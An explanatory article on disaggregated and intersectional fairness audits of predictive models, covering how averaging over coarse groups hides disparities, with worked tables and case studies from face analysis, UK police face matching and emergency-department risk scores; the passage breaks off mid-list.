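# Fairness evaluation at the finest available demographic detail, and what coarse audits miss

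## What a fine-grained fairness evaluation is

A fairness audit compares how well a predictive model works for different groups of people. The model may rank job applicants, flag patients for extra care or transcribe speech. The auditor takes a set of cases with known right answers, sorts the people into groups, and measures the model's performance in each group. The audit is fine-grained when it includes narrow groups, such as Korean women, as well as broad ones, such as women and Asians.

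The measuring part is called disaggregated evaluation, which Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, define as assessing and reporting a system's performance separately for different groups of people. They give the example of a test set with 90 people in group A and 10 in group B. A system that is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B is 90% accurate overall but useless to group B. They also note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires drug makers to report trial results by race, gender and age.

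Barocas and colleagues avoid the word "audit" because in other industries it means an official examination that covers procedures and documents as well as outputs. Much of the fairness literature uses it more loosely, for the whole process of choosing groups, measuring and reaching a verdict. Differences in performance are only one kind of harm. A system can also stereotype or demean people, and detecting this requires other methods.

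### What the auditor measures in each group

Take an invented screening model that has selected or rejected 200 job applicants, and suppose the employer later learned which of them were qualified.

| | Qualified, selected | Qualified, rejected | Unqualified, selected | Unqualified, rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Group B | 24 | 16 | 6 | 54 | 100 |

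The selection rate is the share of a group that the model selects, which is 50% in A and 30% in B. The error rate is the share of a group that the model gets wrong, either by rejecting qualified people or by selecting unqualified ones. It is 20% in A and 22% in B. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the model selects, which is 40 out of 50 in A (80%) and 24 out of 40 in B (60%). The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom the model selects, which is 10 out of 50 in A (20%) and 6 out of 60 in B (10%).

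In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) call a quantity of this kind a base metric when it is computed within one group. The difference between two groups' values is a gap. A meta-metric combines all the groups' values into a single score, such as the highest value minus the lowest. The meta-metric hardly matters with two groups, because anyone can compare two values directly, but Lum and colleagues argue that nobody can judge the disparities by eye when there are hundreds of groups and several candidate models.

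The choice of base metric can determine what an audit finds. An auditor who compared only the error rates in the table would find a gap of 2 points and probably look no further. But the gap in true positive rates is 20 points, and the model rejects qualified applicants from B twice as often as those from A. The error rates are close because the model also selects fewer unqualified people in B, and the two differences nearly cancel.

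Selection rates are practical because the auditor can compute them without knowing who was qualified. But according to the tutorial page *Group Fairness Metrics*, a perfect model cannot have equal selection rates when the share of qualified people differs between groups. In this example, a perfect model would select 50 people from A and 40 from B. The page also states that equal selection rates do not by themselves mean that a model complies with discrimination law.

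Most formal definitions of group fairness have the same shape. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, write it as

|m(G) − m(·)| < ε for every group G,

where m(G) is the base metric in group G, m(·) is the same metric over everybody, and ε is the difference the auditor will tolerate. In the example the true positive rate over all 90 qualified applicants is 71%, so A sits 9 points above it and B 11 points below. With a tolerance of 5 points the model fails. The formula leaves open which groups the auditor has to check.

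### Two ways to make groups finer

An axis is an attribute an auditor uses to sort people, such as sex, age or ethnicity, and a category is one value of that attribute, such as "female" or "Asian". A single-axis audit compares categories on one axis at a time, such as men with women, and then Asian people with Black and white people.

An auditor can define finer demographic groups in two ways. One is to cross axes, such as race and sex, which gives intersectional groups such as Black women, Black men and Asian women. The other is to split a category on one axis, such as dividing "Asian" into Chinese, Indian, Korean and others. An auditor can also do both, which gives groups such as Korean women over 60. A fine group is any group inside a broader one, which is called the coarse group.

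In practice, crossing and splitting differ in the labels they need. If a company has already recorded race and sex, crossing them takes a line of code. Splitting a category usually needs information that nobody collected. If a person ticked "Asian" on a form, the company can't place them in a narrower group without asking again or guessing from other data.

Broad categories can also have a political history that has little to do with how similar their members are. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, discuss "Asian Pacific Islander", a grouping that dates from the late 1960s, when activists sought to unite disparate communities. It includes Hmong, Cambodian, Japanese and Indian Americans. The US census used it in 1990, and again in 2000 even though a 1997 mandate had separated Asians from Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders.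 Wang and colleagues note that variation within a category is socially very different from variation from a second axis, but that both may call for similar technical treatment.

A review of 26 widely cited machine learning papers that proposed fairness algorithms found that crossing demographic axes was still the exception. Sixteen of the algorithms could handle an attribute with more than two values, and only seven of those papers reported results on more than one axis.

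### Crenshaw and the General Motors case

The argument for crossing axes comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who objected in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) that US courts treated discrimination as happening along one axis at a time. Her leading example was *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, a suit by five Black women over layoffs at the company's St. Louis assembly plant.

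The plant laid people off in reverse order of hiring, and it had hired Black women very late. *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the appeal opinion from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, gives the counts. Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. It hired 6 more in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973, which made 155 in a workforce of about 8,500. In January 1974 it cut that workforce by roughly a quarter, keeping only people who had joined by May 1968. Every Black woman in production lost her job, and the janitor was the only Black woman who stayed.

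In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri refused to treat this as a claim about Black women. It held that the plaintiffs could allege race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both", and considered the two claims separately. On the sex claim, the court noted that General Motors had employed women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so it saw no past sex discrimination for the seniority system to carry forward, but those women were white. The court thought the race claim viable but wanted to merge it with another suit against the company. When the judge in that suit refused, the court dismissed the race claim as well.

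In an auditor's terms, the court checked the row for women and found some, but never checked the row for Black women, where the count had been at or near zero for years. Crenshaw concluded that the law protected Black women only to the extent that their experience matched that of white women or of Black men.

The appeal judges said they did not entirely share the trial court's reasoning. They affirmed part of the result on other grounds and sent part of the case back. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has since stated in its *Section 15 Race and Color Discrimination* (2006) that an employer may not discriminate against African American women even if it treats white women and African American men fairly. California added protection for combinations of traits to its statutes in September 2024, the first state to do so according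 to Workforce Bulletin's *California is the first state to adopt intersectionality of protected characteristics*.

Practice seems to lag behind doctrine. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's 2024 bill analysis, *SB 1137 (Smallwood-Cuevas)*, the sponsors cite research in which plaintiffs with combined claims won 15% of their cases, compared with 31% for other plaintiffs. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of judges from differences in the cases themselves. The sponsors partly attribute the gap to the difficulty of assembling evidence.

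Crenshaw's argument also covers more than error rates can measure. She held that the combined experience of racism and sexism is more than their sum, and that adding Black women to an existing scheme of analysis would not be enough. An audit that crosses race with sex addresses only the countable part of her argument. Wang and colleagues concede this limit when they note that quantitative work treats each group as a monolith.

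### How fine to go

For evaluation, Wang and colleagues advise analysing results at the most detailed level possible. They attach several conditions, and the advice is easy to misapply without them.

They qualify this advice with "generally" and apply it only to evaluation. In their experiments on training, the finest labels did not always produce the fairest model. Where a small group's result is noisy, they suggest showing error bars (the range of values that the data leave plausible) and also reporting the result for the larger group. Suppose a model is right about 9 of 12 Korean women over 60. Its accuracy for them is 75%, but a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) runs from about 47% to 91%. The figure for all women over 60 will be steadier but less specific, so a reader needs both.

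The remaining condition concerns labels that the data lack. Wang and colleagues say that if a domain expert has reason to expect harm along an axis nobody recorded, or inside a category nobody split, the auditor should consider collecting more labels, with privacy in mind. The most detailed level possible therefore depends partly on which labels the auditor chooses to collect. An auditor who has only sex and a five-way race field does not meet the standard simply by crossing them.

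This recommendation rests on reasoning. The paper's experiments do not test it, because they study how to train models and keep the level of evaluation fixed. The reasoning still seems sound for a first look at a model, since an auditor can merge fine groups later but cannot recover them from a results table that reports only coarse ones.

### How fast the groups multiply

The trial judge in *DeGraffenreid* worried about new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". This was a poor reason to dismiss the claim, but the number of combinations does grow quickly. There are 2ⁿ combinations of n yes-or-no attributes, and more if any attribute has more than two values.

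Himmelreich and colleagues work through a European example. They take three binary attributes (being non-white, being cisgender, having a same-sex orientation), one attribute with three values (gender as male, female or neither), nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. The number of intersectional groups is

2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592.

A single-axis audit of the same attributes would check 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 9 + 12 = 30 groups. They call their count of 2,592 intersectional groups conservative, because Europe has more than nine ethnic groups and twelve nationalities and they left out age, which the law also protects. Adding five age bands would bring the total to 12,960.

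The 2,592 figure counts only groups in which every attribute is fixed. An auditor might also care about broader groups, such as Roma women of any nationality and orientation. If each axis can either take one of its values or stay open, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 10 × 13 − 1 = 14,039 groups, after subtracting the one that contains everybody.

Auditors can't examine that many groups with equal care, so someone has to decide which axes and categories matter. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (Gohar and Cheng, 2023) lists choosing the right level of detail among the field's distinctive difficulties. The choice also affects how much an audit can prove. Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory evaluations from confirmatory ones, which test a hypothesis stated in advance and must account for everything else that affects performance. They consider confirmatory evaluations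 most feasible for a small number of especially salient groups.

Finer detail also raises privacy concerns. Each extra axis requires another fact, often a sensitive one, about each person in the test data, and the people who supply it may not be the ones who benefit. Fine groups also expose their members more. Lum and colleagues found that crossing race with ten-year age bands in the Adult income data, a standard benchmark drawn from US census records, left many groups with a single member. Publishing the error rate for such a group reveals whether the model was wrong about that person.

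Measurements on groups that small are also close to useless. As Himmelreich and colleagues observe, a model's accuracy on a group of one is either 0% or 100%. Crossing only race and gender leaves some groups in the Adult data with fewer than 50 people. *Intersecting Groups*, from the makers of the open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn, advises auditors who cross attributes to always report each group's size, because some groups will have very few members or none.

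Courts faced this difficulty long before machine learning researchers did. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, another case Crenshaw discusses, a Black woman alleged discrimination in promotions. The court would not let her represent women in general, so she had to rely on statistics for Black women alone. Promoting just two Black women to supervisor would have brought their number to the expected level, and the court declined to infer discrimination from so small a shortfall.

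## How averaging hides a disparity

A model can have the same error rate for women and men, and for Black and white people, yet make nine times as many mistakes about some combinations of race and sex as about others. This could happen in a hypothetical test set of 400 people, with 100 in each combination.

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 18 errors in 100 (18%) | 2 in 100 (2%) | 20 in 200 (10%) |
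| White | 2 in 100 (2%) | 18 in 100 (18%) | 20 in 200 (10%) |
| Both races | 20 in 200 (10%) | 20 in 200 (10%) | 40 in 400 (10%) |

The model is wrong about 18% of Black women and white men but only 2% of Black men and white women, a gap of 16 points. An auditor who compares only the sexes or only the races finds a 10% error rate for each group, and so would report no gap. When the auditor pools all women, the low rate for white women offsets the high rate for Black women. When the auditor pools all Black people, the low rate for Black men offsets it.

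In the original and more extreme example, from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) imagine a classifier that selects only Black men and white women. If race and sex are independent and evenly split, it selects 50% of men, 50% of women and 50% of each race, even though it selects everyone in two of the four race-and-sex groups and no one in the other two. They call this fairness gerrymandering and point out that it can happen without anyone intending it.

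They also used real data, training a model to predict which of 1,994 US communities had high rates of violent crime. They made the model nearly equalise false positive rates, to within 0.03, across 36 groups, which came from splitting each of 18 attributes, mostly about racial composition, at its mean. The researchers then searched more complicated combinations of the same attributes and found a group, containing 67% of the communities, whose false positive rate was 0.26 above the overall rate. It consisted roughly of communities whose police forces had relatively many Black or Hispanic officers or relatively few Asian ones. These were groups of places, and few auditors would have thought to check this one. But the same four researchers repeated the exercise on four datasets in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), and there too, models trained to be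 fair on single attributes often remained unfair to subgroups.

Differences between groups cancel exactly only by coincidence, but averaging can also hide a disparity when the affected group is small. Suppose 5% of the people a company records as "Asian" are Hmong, and the model's error rate is 40% for them and 10% for everyone else in the category. The category's error rate is then 11.5%, only 1.5 percentage points higher than if the rate were 10% for everyone.

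### Why refining can only widen the largest gap

Both kinds of hiding come from the same arithmetic. Take a coarse group C with N members, and divide it into fine groups 1 to k so that everyone belongs to exactly one. Fine group i has Nᵢ members and Eᵢ errors, so its error rate is rᵢ = Eᵢ/Nᵢ. The errors in C are the errors in its parts added together, which gives

r(C) = (E₁ + … + Eₖ)/N = (N₁/N)·r₁ + … + (Nₖ/N)·rₖ.

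The weights N₁/N to Nₖ/N add up to 1, so the coarse rate is a weighted average of the fine rates and must lie between the lowest and the highest of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) derives this bound from the law of total probability.

Let H be the coarse group with the highest rate and L the one with the lowest. At least one fine group inside H has a rate equal to or above H's, and at least one inside L has a rate equal to or below L's. The gap between those two fine groups is therefore at least as large as the gap between H and L. So when an auditor splits the coarse groups into finer ones, the largest gap either stays the same or grows. In the table above, it grows from 0 to 16 points.

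The same reasoning applies to the largest distance from the overall rate and to ratios. In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) prove that if a limit on the ratio of outcome rates holds across every combination of gender, race and nationality, it also holds for gender alone and for gender crossed with nationality. An auditor with reliable results for the finest groups therefore has a guarantee about all the broader ones.

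The weights differ between base metrics, because each metric counts different people.

| Base metric | Weight of a fine group inside its coarse group |
|---|---|
| Selection rate, error rate | its share of all members |
| True positive rate | its share of the qualified members |
| False positive rate | its share of the unqualified members |
| Precision (the share of selected people who are qualified) | its share of the selected members |

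A large group can have little effect on the overall true positive rate if few of its members are qualified. Suppose a test set contains 100 younger women, 80 of them qualified, and 100 older women, 20 of them qualified. The model selects 90% of the qualified younger women but only 50% of the qualified older women. Older women are half of the women in the test set but only a fifth of those qualified, so the true positive rate for all women is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%.

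The result holds only if each fine group fits inside a coarse one, so it does not apply if an auditor replaces one set of age bands with another that cuts across it. People whose finer label is missing need a group of their own, or the fine groups will not add up to the coarse ones. In real samples, the largest gap also widens by chance as groups shrink. According to *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), the uncertainty eventually exceeds the disparity itself.

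Weighting disparities by group size can also hide them. Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's distance from the overall rate by the group's size, because nobody can estimate rates reliably for tiny groups. For selection rates, the size is the group's share of the population. For false positive rates, it is the share of the population that is both in the group and truly negative. With this weighting, low scores for fine groups no longer guarantee low scores for the broad groups that contain them. Suppose a model selects 30% of women and 70% of men, in equal numbers, so that each sex is 20 points from the overall rate of 50%. Each sex scores 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Now cross sex with ten ethnic groups of equal size and leave the selection rates as they are. Each of the 20 fine groups scores 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so the model looks ten times fairer. Foulds and colleagues point out that an auditor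 who uses this measure must also check the broad groups explicitly. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) gives an example of a model that is fair to subgroups by this measure but has a disparity of 0.4 on a single demographic attribute.

### Metrics that compare pairs of people

Many models produce a score instead of a decision, and auditors often judge the scores by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case (say, a qualified applicant) above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

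The averaging argument fails for AUC because AUC is computed over pairs of people, who can come from different fine groups. Suppose younger women score 0.9 if they are qualified and 0.6 if they are not, while older women score 0.5 and 0.2. The model ranks perfectly within each age group, so both AUCs are 1. But it ranks every qualified older woman below every unqualified younger one. If the four sets of women are equally large, a quarter of the pairs are in the wrong order, and the AUC for all women is 0.75, lower than for either age group.

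Refining the groups can then shrink the largest gap. If the model ranks all men perfectly, regardless of age, the AUC gap between the sexes is 0.25. Crossing sex with age produces four groups that each have an AUC of 1, so the gap disappears. An auditor who reported only the finest groups would miss the problem for older women.

*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) splits the overall AUC into within-group terms and cross-group terms, which compare positives from one group with negatives from another. The weight of each term is one group's share of the positives times the other's share of the negatives. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on records from COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending, with people who did not reoffend within two years as the positives and people who reoffended violently as the negatives. The AUC within each race was similar,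 though slightly higher for Black people (0.737) than for white people (0.701). But the model ranked a Black non-reoffender as safer than a white violent reoffender only 60.4% of the time, and a white non-reoffender as safer than a Black violent reoffender 81.3% of the time. An auditor who relies on AUC should therefore report the coarse groups and the cross-group figures along with the fine groups.

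### Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, a difference between two groups disappears or reverses within subgroups of the data. It is easy to confuse with fairness gerrymandering because averaging causes both. Foulds and colleagues give an example of the paradox in university admissions, using numbers adapted from a medical study.

| | Gender A admitted | Gender B admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
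| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Gender A has a higher admission rate than gender B within each race but a lower rate overall. Each gender's overall rate is an average of its rates within each race, weighted by the share of its applicants who belong to that race. The university admits race 2 at a lower rate, and three quarters of gender A's applicants belong to race 2, compared with under a quarter of gender B's.

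The refinement result still holds here. The largest gap is 5 points between genders, 16 between races, and 24 among the four fine groups. The result concerns only the size of the largest gap, so it does not determine which group is behind in any particular comparison.

Simpson's paradox requires unequal weights. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a reversal cannot occur if the splitting variable is uncorrelated with the groups being compared. Fairness gerrymandering can occur without this imbalance, as in the table at the start of this section, which has 100 people in every cell. It does require the gap to reverse between subgroups, with women faring worse than men among Black people and better than men among white people.

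The best-known reversal also shows that a finer comparison is not always the right one. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) discusses admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973, when 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. Women had the higher rate in most of the departments the paper shows, but the overall rates reversed this because men and women applied to departments in different proportions. Department is not a demographic axis. Whether it excuses the overall gap depends on why women applied where they did, and the admission rates don't show why.

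### Estimating fine gaps from coarse results

Auditors often have results for only one demographic attribute at a time, or too little data to measure every combination of attributes. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, worked out when single-attribute results are enough to recover the gaps between intersectional groups. They measure disparity as the largest logarithm of the ratio between any two intersectional groups' outcome rates.

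They start with an ideal case. Suppose that the axes are independent in the population, so that women make up the same share of every race, and also independent among the people whom the model selects. Then the selection rate of a fine group follows from the single-axis rates:

r(Black women) = r × [r(women)/r] × [r(Black people)/r],

where r is the overall selection rate. Say the model selects 30% of everyone, 24% of women and 36% of men, 25% of Black people and 35% of white people. The formula gives 20% for Black women and 42% for white men. Men have 1.5 times the selection rate of women, white people have 1.4 times that of Black people, and the largest ratio between fine groups is the product, 2.1. On the logarithmic scale the single-axis gaps simply add up.

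Molina and Loiseau call the assumptions "too strong conditions to actually expect". For the formula to work for rejections as well as selections, the axes must also be independent among the rejected. A yes-or-no model can then have a gap on at most one axis, because gaps on two axes would make those axes correlated in the population.

The formula fails badly in the gerrymandering case. It predicts 10% for all four groups when applied to the error rates at the start of this section. Race and sex are independent among the 400 people but far from independent among the 40 errors, 36 of which involve Black women or white men. Molina and Loiseau give a similar counterexample, in which every single-axis rate is 1/2 while the fine groups have rates of 3/4 and 1/4.

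For data that violate the assumptions, they derive an upper bound. It allows a fraction δ of randomly drawn comparisons between groups to exceed it, and it adds a penalty for dependence between the axes:

bound = (sum of the single-axis gaps, in logarithms) + 2√2 × s\*/√δ.

s\* is zero when the axes are independent both in the population and within each predicted outcome, and it grows as they become more dependent. With δ at 10%, an s\* of 0.1 multiplies the permitted ratio between groups by 2.4, and an s\* of 1 by more than 7,000. So the bound is informative only when the axes are close to independent.

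Molina and Loiseau trained a model to predict poverty from 1990 US census data and tested 12 different sets of eight protected attributes. The simple estimate, which adds up the single-axis gaps, came reasonably close to the true value on average. The bounds were loose, and Molina and Loiseau concede that the bounds "are not very effective". The estimate improved when they merged some of the axes, treating a pair such as race and sex as one axis wherever every merged group had enough data.

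An auditor can compute the simple estimate from published single-axis tables. The bound also requires records that show all of a person's attributes together with the model's prediction, because s\* depends on them. Someone with such records could cross the axes directly, so the method is mainly useful when there are many axes and few people in each combination. Even then, the estimate can be far too low, and an auditor couldn't tell from the single-axis figures.

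There is little evidence on how often single-axis results mislead in practice. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) studied a related question, whether the effects of single attributes predict the effects of pairs. They had 13 open language models answer questionnaire items about 10,000 synthetic Indian personas, each with six attributes, such as caste, religion and gender identity. They then predicted the answers for 738 pairs of attribute values by adding the single-attribute effects. On average, only about 3.0% of the pairs departed detectably from the prediction. The combination of gender identity and sexual orientation showed the largest departure in every model.

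By this test, the table at the start of the section shows a large interaction. Since neither sex nor race has any effect alone, the predicted rate for Black women is 10%, but the actual rate is 8 points higher. Rahul and colleagues found that a common criterion, which flags a combination when it fares worse than each of its attributes alone, does not distinguish such interactions from the sum of two separate effects. It can also miss an interaction when the separate effects nearly cancel each other.

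The 3.0% figure is only mildly reassuring. The study covered pairs of attributes and measured which traits the models attribute to people, not errors or harm. It also missed some interactions for lack of data. When the researchers changed attributes within individual personas, they found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models. Effects that add up without interacting still matter. If a model's error rate is 5 points higher for women than for men and 5 points higher for Black people than for white people, and these effects add, the rate is 10 points higher for Black women than for white men, twice the gap for either attribute alone.

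### When a coarse audit is enough

A coarse audit is enough when the model performs equally well on the fine groups inside each category. If Black women have the same error rate as white women, and Black men the same as white men, then comparing women with men gives the largest gap among the four groups.

Coarse data cannot show that this condition holds. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate in all four groups of the opening example. If the rate for Black women and white men rises by any amount up to 10 points, and the rate for the other two groups falls by the same amount, every single-axis rate stays at 10%. An auditor who sees only those rates cannot distinguish a model with equal error rates across the four groups from one with a gap of 20 points. Even a sample of 40,000 people would only give a more precise estimate of the same 10%.

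Coarse results still limit what a finer audit could find. A gap between coarse groups means there is a gap at least as large between some of the fine groups, so, chance aside, a model that fails a coarse audit on its largest gap would fail a finer one too. Coarse results also cap each fine group's error rate. If a group makes up a share w of its category, its error rate cannot exceed the category's rate divided by w. Black women are half of all women in the example, so their error rate can be at most 20%. But if a category has an error rate of 2%, a group that makes up a twentieth of it could still have a rate of 40%. To measure the error rate of a group that small, an auditor needs finer labels for at least some of the people in the category.

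## What finer groups have revealed in face analysis and emergency medicine

An auditor can create finer labels or find an organisation that already has them. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, labelled 1,270 faces by skin type so that they could group them by both skin type and sex. Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, used records from a Boston hospital where patients could identify as, for example, Korean or Cape Verdean instead of only Asian or Black.

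### Crossing skin type with sex

Some commercial products guess from a photo whether a person is a man or a woman. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). Existing test sets were poorly suited to comparing skin types because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another.

The researchers therefore collected official portraits of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and their populations differ widely in skin colour. A dermatologist determined each person's type on the six-point Fitzpatrick skin scale, and the researchers merged the types into two groups, "lighter" and "darker". They recorded sex as female or male based on names, titles and appearance.

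IBM's product had the highest overall error rate of the three.

| IBM error rate | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker skin | 34.7% | 12.0% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 7.1% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| All skin types | 20.3% | 5.6% | 12.1% |

A single-axis audit would have found error-rate gaps of 15 points between the sexes and 19 between skin types, enough to fail the product, so this isn't a case of fairness gerrymandering. But the audit would have missed that the product was wrong about a third of darker-skinned women, an error rate 34 points higher than for lighter-skinned men. The combined effect of skin type and sex was also larger than the sum of their separate effects. Compared with lighter-skinned men, the error rate was 11.7 points higher for darker-skinned men and 6.8 points higher for lighter-skinned women. If those differences simply added, the error rate for darker-skinned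 women would be 18.8%, about 16 points below the actual figure.

The other products also did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 20.8% for Microsoft and 34.5% for Face++. Face++ was wrong about 0.7% of darker-skinned men and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, so its error rate was higher for darker skin only among women.

Most of the darker-skinned people came from African parliaments, whose portraits might have differed in quality from the European ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore also analyzed South Africa alone, where members of parliament have a wide range of skin types, and found the same pattern.

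All three companies released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini retested them for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested two companies that the original audit had left out, and found error rates for the same group of 31.4% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos. This suggests that publishing results by company put pressure on the companies named, though we can't know what they would have done otherwise.

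### Face recognition in 2025 and 2026

Face recognition software compares two photos to decide whether they show the same person, or searches a database for a match, which is a different task from guessing someone's sex. It has become very accurate. Grother (2026) says in *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that a recent leading algorithm will always find a person who is in the database if the photos are good enough and not too old. He lists demographics among the caveats.

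The remaining differences are mostly in false positives, where the software matches a photo to the wrong person. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test with eight groups, men and women born in each of four regions (East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe). NIST uses country of birth because it has no detailed ethnicity data. It splits Asia because a single category would combine people who look too different.

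For each algorithm, NIST sets the match threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who aren't in the database return a false match, then applies that threshold to everyone. With one algorithm, East Asian women had about 200 times the false positive rate of Eastern European women. With another, West African women had 19 times the rate. With a third, no group had more than 3 times the rate of Eastern European women.

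These ratios partly reflect group sizes in the database, which contains 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman has more chances to go wrong. Dividing each rate by the size of the group, as NIST suggests, would reduce the ratio from 200 to about 60.

Adding age can widen the range again. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports the best and worst results across 50 groups, formed by combining five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. In an example from the leaderboard slides, NIST set one algorithm to mistake one person for another about once in 33,000 comparisons overall. The rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. An audit by region and sex alone would have averaged the older women with younger ones.

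NIST found that false positives are generally more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and very young. But there are exceptions, and some algorithms show little difference between groups, so an auditor needs results for the product and version in use.

### UK police face matching

UK police search custody photos in the Police National Database for faces that resemble an unknown suspect's. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested version 5.5 of the Cognitec software used for these searches. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies, and searched for them among about 180,000 police photos the laboratory had balanced by sex and ethnicity.

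The table shows how often a search for someone who was not in the database returned a false match, at a threshold of 0.8.

| False positive rate | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.0% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Black | 9.9% | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| White | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| All | 3.8% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

The largest gap is 2.3 points by sex, 5.5 by ethnicity and 9.9 when the two are combined. The overall rate for Black people describes neither sex well, since Black men had a rate close to that of white people. Asian men had a higher rate than Asian women, although that difference could be due to chance. The test included only 60 Black women, and the laboratory's standard error implies a range of roughly 5% to 15% for their rate. Even so, the difference between Black women and Black men is far too large to attribute to chance.

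Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 eliminated false matches for every group, but the software then found the right person in only 91.9% of searches where that person was in the database, down from 99.0%. At 0.9 it missed Black men most often, finding them 83.0% of the time, compared with 99.0% for Asian men. So the worst-served fine group depended on both the base metric and the threshold.

When police search a face database, a false match mainly affects the person in the database whose face comes up, because the police may treat them as a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the searched photo. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would be falsely matched if the people searched for had the same demographics as people arrested by police. Black women account for about 1% of arrests but would make up 9% of the top false matches at a loose threshold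 of 0.7. White men account for 69% of arrests and would make up 29%. These figures are only illustrative because the laboratory's database was demographically balanced, unlike a real one. The laboratory also noted that whom the police search for can matter more than the software's bias.

Such errors have led to wrongful arrests elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented cases in the United States as of March 2026.

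The British results caused a dispute when they were published in December 2025. The ICO, the UK data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed not to have been told of the bias earlier. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and had won permission to use the more biased one. Cognitec said in Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that later versions of its software had greatly reduced the bias.

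The software chosen for a new national matching service did much better on the same photos. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, at any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on the software's own scale, it found every person who was in the database and returned no false matches. The groups' results differed only outside that range. At a much looser setting, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.6% for Black men, though differences among the six groups were not statistically significant.

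A perfect score on 401 people still leaves some doubt. If none of 60 Black women produces a false match, the true rate among Black women could still be as high as 5%. Most of the photos were also clear and well posed, which crime scene images often aren't.

Police are testing live facial recognition, which scans passers-by, in the same way. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no statistically significant demographic differences at two of three thresholds, and does not give the result for the third and loosest. Each fine group has only about 50 to 90 people, so the tests could have missed real differences.

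### Splitting race categories in an emergency department

Movva and colleagues studied 418,000 emergency visits by 201,000 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They compared four coarse groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic/Latino and white) with 26 fine ones. Four of the fine groups, one within each coarse group, are for patients who gave no further detail. The other 22 range in size from 250 patients (Cuban) to 4,221 ("other European").

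They examined five risk scores. Two are simple formulas already in clinical use, NEWS and CART, which estimate from age and vital signs how likely a patient is to deteriorate. The other three are statistical models that the researchers trained on 64 facts about each patient, such as age, symptoms and past illnesses. Each model predicts one outcome:

- admission to hospital (about 45% of visits)
- death in hospital or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours (about 6%)
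- a return to the emergency department within 72 hours of leaving (about 3%)

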